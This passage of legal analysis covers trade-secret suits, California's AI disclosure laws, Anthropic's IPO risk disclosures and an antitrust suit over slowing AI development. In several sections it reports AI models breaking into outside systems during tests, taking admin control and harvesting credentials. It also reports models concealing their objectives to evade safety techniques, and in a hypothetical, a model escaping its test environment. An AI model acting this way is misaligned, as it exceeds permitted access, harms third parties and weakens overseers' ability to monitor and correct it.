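The order came within five days, while Florida has waited more than two months for a ruling on its request to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. But even five days could be too slow to protect model weights. xAI dated the alleged copying to July 25, more than five weeks before the order, and a thief can pass on a copy of a model within hours. Lin also had power over Li because Li was within reach of an American court and wanted a career in the industry, neither of which is true of a foreign intelligence service.

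### The suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to get source code and other secrets. xAI alleged that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link, probably to online storage, the day before he copied the code. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) said that the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload to it. OpenAI added that Li had never started work there and had not given it any code. It also said that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI what information was missing, so that OpenAI could look for it, and had received no reply.

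Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, and gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

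xAI's new version alleged that OpenAI had encouraged a recent recruit to discuss his work at his previous employer. On June 15 Lin dismissed the suit again, this time without permission to amend. Asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At most, xAI had described a company passively receiving information, which the federal act does not forbid.

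xAI appealed in July. OpenAI then asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). To get the money, OpenAI has to show that xAI sued in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that it was wrong. Neither the appeal court nor Lin appears to have ruled on these requests by early December.

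So the suit only forced OpenAI to defend itself. The company already required recruits to agree not to bring or use their former employers' confidential information, and no judge told it to screen them more strictly. The case also ended before the court considered how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, predicts that proving use will be among the hardest problems in such cases. A stolen training method leaves no obvious mark in the finished model, so xAI would have needed OpenAI's training code and internal records, which companies rarely disclose, especially to a rival's experts.

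A suit with better evidence of the company's own involvement might get that far. In July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI of stealing hardware secrets, and alleged that OpenAI's hardware chief had told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. But Apple's case is about consumer devices, so even winning outright would not make OpenAI's models safer.

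### Whether the law makes models more secure

Trade-secret law rewards security, because an owner that has not taken reasonable measures to protect its information cannot sue over its loss. xAI therefore told the court about its background checks, encryption and dedicated security teams, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. OpenAI had an equally strong reason to find weaknesses in that security. It alleged that xAI's employees used personal messaging apps on their own phones for work, and that some kept receiving xAI's information after they had left.

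If that is true, it is useful to know, because an outsider who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. But "reasonable" is a modest standard. Courts have often accepted passwords, limited access and confidentiality agreements, which would not stop a determined government. There is no public sign that xAI or OpenAI improved its protection of weights because of these suits, and xAI's suit against Li was mainly about source code.

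Prosecution is a stronger deterrent than a civil suit, because the prospect of prison may discourage employees who would risk being sued. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI supercomputers while working secretly with Chinese technology companies. But his prosecution, like a civil suit, came after the copying.

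### Weights, test results and incident records

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily work it out. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify. Trade secrets need no registration or advance approval, so a company's claim often goes untested until someone disputes it in court.

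The weights of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, easily meet both conditions, because the developer restricts access to them and a competitor that obtained them would save the cost of training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta has often done, they are no longer secret. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, so a rival that trains its own model on another model's answers may break the terms of service without stealing the weights.

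An evaluation result, such as a finding that an unreleased model can take over a well-defended company network without human help, is harder to classify. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, by Yale legal researcher Julius Hattingh (2025), argues that the fact that a developer has achieved a capability can be a trade secret if it would help competitors. On that view, the finding might qualify because it could show a rival that a line of research works. The testing method has a stronger claim to protection, since a competitor could copy it. The finding's claim is weaker still if the developer wants to hide it mainly because it would alarm customers or regulators, since the act doesn't protect information merely because disclosing it would be embarrassing.

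A trade-secret claim is usually weakest for a record of a safety incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI did. A competitor gains little from knowing the date, the victim or the damage. Parts of the record could still be secret, such as the design of OpenAI's test environment or a description of the training that produced the behaviour. Hattingh says knowledge of what does not work can qualify, so even an analysis of a failure may contain trade secrets. A company with a good case for redacting parts of a record may be tempted to withhold all of it.

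### What secrecy protects

Safety is a serious reason to keep some of this information from the public. Stolen weights are dangerous, and a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could teach a reader to do the same. Trade-secret protection can also help overseers, because a developer keeps its rights when it shows its records to METR under a confidentiality agreement. Without that protection, it might share less.

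Trade-secret law protects information according to its commercial value, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to disclose. The law doesn't stop a developer from publishing the weights of a hazardous model, but it may let the developer hide an efficient testing method that would be harmless to disclose and that outsiders need to understand to judge a safety claim. A rule written for safety would have developers withhold details that help attackers and release most of the rest.

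### The challenge to California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether AI generated any of it. The law applies to models released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exemption for trade secrets. It also has no enforcement provision of its own, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law.

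xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it published a short summary that, it said, gave away no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs without suing.

xAI's main argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Publication destroys a secret, so xAI argues that California is in effect taking its property and paying nothing. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, divides the argument into two versions. In the bolder one, forced publication is a taking in itself,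 like seizing land for a road. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case that way.

In the more conventional version, a judge weighs the owner's economic loss, the purpose of the law, and whether the owner invested with a reasonable expectation that the information would stay secret. *Monsanto* shows how much that expectation matters. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, some of it while federal law promised confidentiality. The court held that publishing the data submitted under that promise could be a taking, but that publishing data submitted after Congress withdrew the promise was not.

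California has good answers to this argument. It requires only a summary, and xAI could reveal that it filters its data without revealing how. A state can also set conditions for selling in its market, and California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. Hattingh adds that AI companies had no long tradition of secrecy to rely on, because the industry is new and they could expect regulation. The state's position is weakest on older models, because a company can leave a market to avoid a future duty, but xAI cannot undo its release of a model before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024.

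xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the law covers only commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely. Under the test that the trial court applied, the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry instead of its own data. xAI had not alleged, for example, that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. To win on this point, xAI will have to tell the court more about the information it wants to protect, but it can ask to do so under seal.

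xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the law probably regulated commercial speech because it helps people choose between models, and he rejected the idea that no consumer could use the information. But the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state demands more than it needs.

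xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. In July California defended AB 2013 there as a rule about "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for stronger speech rights, took California's side. Its page on the case, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), explains its view that courts should be lenient towards laws that require accurate information about products. The appeal court does not appear to have decided the case by early December.

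The summaries have a limited connection to safety. AI researchers supporting California told the court that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A contaminated model has seen the test questions in training, so its score is weak evidence of its ability or safety. Hattingh also mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material that makes a model misbehave. But a list of general sources and approximate sizes will rarely expose either problem. Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's summary as particularly general. If California accepts summaries like that, xAI's property claim becomes much weaker, and the public learns very little.

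The appeal matters more as a precedent for laws that require developers to publish safety information. The property argument poses little threat to SB 53, which exempts trade secrets. The speech argument is a greater threat because it would apply to published safety frameworks as well as data summaries. A ruling for xAI on that ground could weaken disclosure duties for the whole industry.

### What developers can remove from safety documents

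SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Hattingh criticised the rule while the bill was pending, along with similar proposals in New York, Michigan and Illinois. He gave the example of a new, efficient safety test that a competitor could copy after learning its basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the entire description, and readers would have to trust a result without knowing how the developer obtained it. He also noted that California's bill, unlike the other three, gave the attorney general no specific right to request the full text. The attorney general can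 still use an ordinary investigative subpoena, as Rob Bonta did when he investigated OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

The rule is also difficult for developers, because a safety document may contain a supplier's secrets as well as their own. Martinez (2025) points out that a developer may break its confidentiality agreement with the supplier if it redacts too little, and risks a state penalty if it redacts too much.

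Hattingh proposes barring developers from withholding a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk or the developer's protection against it. The attorney general could challenge a redaction, and the developer could suggest another way to convey the same facts. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials test companies' secrecy claims. The proposal is sensible, and the danger of misuse is not a good objection to it, because a developer could still remove instructions for an attack on grounds of public safety. The developer would lose only the power to hide important safety information for commercial reasons.

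Incident reports are even less visible. Under SB 53, developers send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law even if they contain no trade secrets. Officials may share a report with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets, security and public safety, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that combine incidents and omit companies' names.

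### What courts keep from the public

When companies exchange confidential documents in a lawsuit, a federal judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read them and for what purpose. Under the San Francisco federal court's model order for trade-secret cases, only outside lawyers, approved experts and a few others may see the most sensitive documents. Experts examine source code on a computer with no internet connection. An expert who found evidence that a model was dangerous generally could not publish that evidence or use it outside the case.

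The rules for keeping a document secret become stricter once a party files it with the court. In the Ninth Circuit, a company needs compelling reasons to seal evidence that bears closely on the merits, and it should ask to hide only the sensitive passages. A genuine trade secret normally qualifies, but fear of bad publicity does not. Most documents that companies exchange in a lawsuit are never filed, however, and a settlement usually keeps them out of the court file permanently.

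Florida law has an unusual exception to trade-secret protection that could matter in the state's suit against OpenAI. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids state courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard, and it protects trade secrets only if they are irrelevant to such a hazard. Because a federal judge sent the case back to state court in Highlands County, OpenAI may find it harder to keep evidence about ChatGPT's dangers confidential. But the act defines a hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", which fits the deaths that Florida blames on ChatGPT much better than the test results of an unreleased OpenAI model.

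## Securities law: what Anthropic had to tell investors about safety

Trade-secret law helps a company keep information private, but a company that sells shares to the public must disclose a great deal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on October 26, contains its prospectus, the document investors are supposed to base their decision on. The registration took effect on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading was due to begin on Nasdaq the next day.

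The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. By the time it closed on November 20, the banks had also exercised their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that this brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length is a poor measure of danger, since the risk factors for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

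Anthropic told investors that four of its models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one model used a password it had found to take administrator control of an outside system, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. This is consistent with its September report, in which it also concluded that the models had been reckless. An investor who knew about the lack of evidence but not the conclusion of recklessness would have too favourable a picture.

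The filing also discusses Anthropic's control over its models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned one could undermine that work or affect the training of its successors. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic added that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

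Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft prospectus that the financial return on safety spending is unclear, according to a September report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

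The wording on extinction is more distant. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that this is brief, in the passive voice and much milder than what the company believes. He has a point, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But investors could easily find that estimate, so a court would probably not find its omission misleading.

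Securities law requires a company to disclose the financial risks to investors of its restraint as well as its recklessness. The legal disputes in Anthropic's filing include the FTC's inquiry and a conflict with the Pentagon. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that an appeal panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned that it could lose customers over the dispute. It also expects that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash'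 over AI safety*).

Much of the safety information was already public, including the break-ins. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had published a voluntary risk report that raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models because of the break-ins. The risk report also described how a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work. One of these models, among Anthropic's most capable, ran for about two weeks without filters that block biological-weapons requests. Unlike with a voluntary report, investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus without proving that anyone lied.

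### How investors can sue

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, on the day it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably, which gives the banks a reason to question a developer about its safety tests before the sale. There is no public record of what Anthropic's 22 banks asked.

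Damages depend on how far the share price falls below the offer price. If a false statement about safety caused Anthropic's shares to fall 25% below the $83 offer price, the maximum claim would be about $23 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate for the nine state cases against OpenAI. The actual sum would almost certainly be smaller. A company can reduce damages by proving that something else caused the fall, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that plaintiffs must trace their shares to the registration statement. Tracing becomes very difficult once employees and early investors start selling other shares on the same market.

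For later statements, investors mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids deception in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule applies to both private and listed companies, and it covers interviews and blog posts as well as formal filings. But investors have to show that the company lied or was reckless, and under a 1995 law they must plead facts that strongly imply this before they can demand internal documents. A shareholder who suspects a developer of hiding a bad test result therefore usually needs evidence from a leak, a whistleblower or a government investigation first.

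| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement on its effective date | Any statement connected with trading in the company's securities |
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | People who bought or sold because of the deception |
| State of mind | Irrelevant to the company's liability | Intent or recklessness |
| Silence | Covered if the rules required the fact | Covered only if it makes another statement misleading |
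| Damages | The fall below the offer price | The loss that the deception caused |

Under both provisions, the fact must be material. The Supreme Court treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would very probably see it as significantly changing the overall picture. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. An unlikely disaster can therefore be material if it would ruin the company. This standard suits frontier AI better than the FTC's unfairness test, which requires likely injury.

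### Calling a risk hypothetical after it has happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges of this kind. For more than two years it had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, even though it had known since 2015 that a researcher had passed some of that data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

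Alphabet's shareholders brought a similar claim. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed personal data on its social network, Google+. Alphabet reported no material change in its risks in its next two quarterly reports. The Ninth Circuit let the main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. This is the closest precedent for a securities suit over safety against a frontier developer, because investors sued over a technical failure that the company knew about and had not disclosed.

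Anthropic described its break-ins and the circumvention of its safeguards as past events, which protects it from this objection. A sentence it added on November 2 is harder to judge. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic wrote that "we may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

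The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of that research rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

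On November 5, three days after the amendment, METR published a study of Anthropic based on extensive access to the company. According to AP (2026), the study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

If Cotra is right, and the wording stayed the same until November 18, Anthropic described something as possible when it had already happened. It would still have good defences. Applying the threshold requires judgement about what the company expects and what is causing the acceleration, so Anthropic could have honestly and reasonably disagreed with her. METR's findings were also public nearly two weeks before the shares were priced. And many investors would welcome faster progress, in which case disclosing it would not cause the loss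 a plaintiff needs.

The added sentence is nevertheless the best sign that securities law affected what Anthropic said about safety. A company must correct its registration statement if a material fact changes before the sale, and Anthropic added the sentence only a week after first making the statement public. The sentence added little to public knowledge, because METR's study would have revealed the acceleration within days anyway.

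The SEC may also have asked for changes. Rijo describes the amendment as mainly an update of the accounts, which suggests it was not a response to the agency. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. From mid-December, those letters could show whether SEC staff questioned Anthropic about safety.

### A worked example: the model that failed its tests

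Suppose a listed developer announces that its new model "passed every pre-release test and is safe to release". Two weeks earlier, its security team had reported that the model escaped its test environment in 6 of 40 runs and recommended a delay. The head of research read that report before approving the announcement. In May, the model breaks into several customers' networks and a newspaper publishes the security team's report. The developer's share price falls from $100 to $78 that day, while similar companies' shares fall by 2%.

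The claim about passing every test is a false statement of fact. "Safe to release" is an opinion, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out known facts that undercut its basis. Investors would care about a defect that could drive away customers. The head of research knew the truth, which is strong evidence of intent. If the report had never reached anyone involved in the announcement, the fraud claim could fail.

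After allowing for the general fall, the loss is about $20 a share. People who bought a total of 100 million shares between the announcement and the newspaper story could claim up to $2 billion. The developer would reply that much of the fall came from the break-ins themselves, which would have hurt the price even if the developer had told the truth. Both sides would hire economists to argue about how much of the fall the break-ins caused.

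But investors could sue the developer for making the same claim in the prospectus for its first sale of shares, even if its executives sincerely believed the claim.

If the developer announces that the model escaped in 6 of 40 runs, releases it anyway, and the same break-ins follow, shareholders have no good claim. Securities law would have influenced the release only if the developer had found that announcement too embarrassing to make and fixed the model instead.

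### Whether the warnings bind Anthropic to anything

Lawyers arguably write risk factors to protect the company. Judges generally reject claims over a forecast that came with specific warnings. For listed companies, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 adds a statutory defence for forecasts with meaningful warnings, although the defence does not cover a first public offering. Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings included rogue AI, so someone who then bought its shares would struggle to claim that the company had not disclosed that risk.

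The warnings also do not commit Anthropic to acting on them. The company can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow development unless the whole industry does.

The State of AI made the opposing argument in September, before the filing. It argued that discussing extinction had carried unusually few consequences for Anthropic, and that a prospectus would change this because officers and directors have to sign it. That is too strong for the passage on extinction, which mostly reports that people have concerns. The argument is more convincing for claims that can be checked, such as Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of its models trying to evade oversight. If internal records contradicted that statement, investors would have a dated statement to sue over.

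The warnings could also be evidence against later reassurances. If an executive tells investors in 2027 that Anthropic can reliably measure its models' alignment, plaintiffs can point out that the company expected this ability to decline, which would help them prove that the executive knew better or was reckless. People injured by a model could use the same warnings in a negligence case to show that Anthropic had foreseen the danger. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

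The filing restricts how reassuring Anthropic can later be, but the sceptic is right that it does not oblige the company to delay, test or secure a model. A cautious lawyer would keep the warnings and remove the reassurances, which would make the company's statements more accurate without necessarily making its models safer.

### Harm to people who own no shares

Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He notes that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Both may harm workers without Anthropic losing any money. He proposes a second document, a public risk statement, about the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. Anthropic already has a related duty as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has to balance shareholders' interests against those of other people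 and a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people and that purpose, but Chakravorti cites criticism that Anthropic's reports describe its efforts and not the results.

The gap between investors' losses and the public's is widest for the largest disasters, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, an accident that does $1 trillion of damage and one that does $10 trillion could both reduce its shares to zero, so investors would have no financial reason to distinguish between them. Insurance might not cover the rest. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry. Anthropic was warning investors about uninsured losses, but the same shortfall could leave victims with nobody able to compensate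 them.

### The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an SEC case or shareholder suit over a frontier developer's claims about the safety of its models. The 2024 whistleblower complaint against OpenAI was about its exit agreements, not what it had told investors. But the SEC has brought several cases against smaller companies for exaggerating their use of AI.

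In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle with the SEC. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but had never built that ability. In January 2025 Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, settled with the SEC without paying a penalty. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, although people abroad were helping with most orders.

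Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. He had told investors that AI completed purchases without human help, while contract workers allegedly completed nearly all of them by hand. Nate was a private company, so a developer's founder can face fraud charges even if the developer is not publicly listed.

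In each case the SEC could compare a specific claim with how the product worked at the time. A developer's claim that it monitors every hacking test would be equally easy to check, but a claim that a model is aligned would be much harder, because experts disagree about how to measure alignment.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a listed software company that Russian hackers had compromised, was more closely related to safety. SolarWinds had described its password and access controls on its website, mainly for customers. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about that page continue, because investors could read it too. By the same reasoning, a false statement in a listed developer's safety framework or model report could be securities fraud. But the SEC dropped the case in November 2025 without a penalty, so any similar case against an AI developer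 would depend on the priorities of the commissioners in office.

### What changes once a developer is listed

Selling shares in a private company already exposes a developer to Rule 10b-5. If it lists its shares, it must also file regular reports that update its disclosures about risk, and its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify them. Listing also makes fraud suits easier to bring as class actions. Courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so investors don't each have to prove that they read the false statement.

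Listed companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The rule defines an incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or the information on them, which leaves a gap for AI developers. If OpenAI had been listed in 2026, its models' exploitation of its internal package service might have counted as an incident, but their attack on Hugging Face's servers would not have counted by itself, however serious it was for Hugging Face.

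The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, even if they tell only a manager. An Anthropic researcher who reasonably believes the company has misled investors about its safeguards can now raise this internally with federal protection, and has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department about any retaliation. Before the listing, the researcher would generally have had to go to the SEC for comparable protection.

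Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee its most important risks. These suits belong to corporate law, and owners of private companies can bring them too, but a listing creates many more potential plaintiffs. In 2021 a Delaware court let one proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and create an ombudsman for employees' concerns. Few such suits get that far, because plaintiffs have to show bad faith. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, so its directors have reason to make sure reports of failed safety tests reach them.

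Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to change its policies by voting. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes Anthropic's warning that investors may find it hard to replace directors. This structure could protect safety spending from impatient shareholders, but it would equally protect management from shareholders who thought the company was taking too much risk.

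Those shareholders do have one new option, which is to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. In a private public benefit corporation, only people who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring that suit, which meant a stake of about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. In a listed one, $2 million is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Winning would be hard, because Delaware law accepts almost any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

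## Antitrust law: the suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development

A developer that delays a model on its own may lose customers to its rivals and disappoint its shareholders, so it would prefer the rivals to delay too, but antitrust law limits what they can promise one another. On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) in the federal court for Northern California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Florida, by contrast, wants a judge to restrain OpenAI's development of new models.

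### The public exchange of September 12

Six days before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried about AI's growing role in building its own successors, and about the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought more capable agents could repeat with catastrophic results.

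Amodei proposed that each developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

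Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers allege that the companies did most of their coordinating in this exchange. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

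The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as good for safety because he thinks private agreements among powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI. The court appears to have made no significant ruling by early December.

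### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company acting alone cannot violate it, so the subscribers have to prove an agreement. The agreement can be unwritten or even unspoken, but the companies must have consciously committed themselves to a common scheme. If one airline raises its fares and the others notice and follow, they have not necessarily agreed to anything.

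The Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made this distinction matter from the start of a case. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour plus a bare allegation of conspiracy is not enough. Such facts might include private meetings, or decisions that would make no commercial sense unless a company's rivals did the same. If the subscribers' complaint fails this test, they will probably never see the AI companies' internal messages.

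The July statement helps the subscribers because, if slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, several companies slowing down at once would suggest coordination. The subscribers can also rely on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the manager of a cinema chain had sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that competitors who knowingly accept an invitation to join a common plan can form a conspiracy even if they never speak to one another. Amodei's essay was arguably such an invitation, and each rival could see how the others answered.

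But the distributors carried out the plan, whereas Amodei's rivals endorsed an essay that described coordination as something the companies still had to arrange, with the government's help. Agreeing with an opinion does not commit a company to a release date, and none of the statements Huamani reports contains a date, a limit on training, or a way to check that the others comply. The companies are also allowed to lobby together for regulation, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to campaign jointly for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

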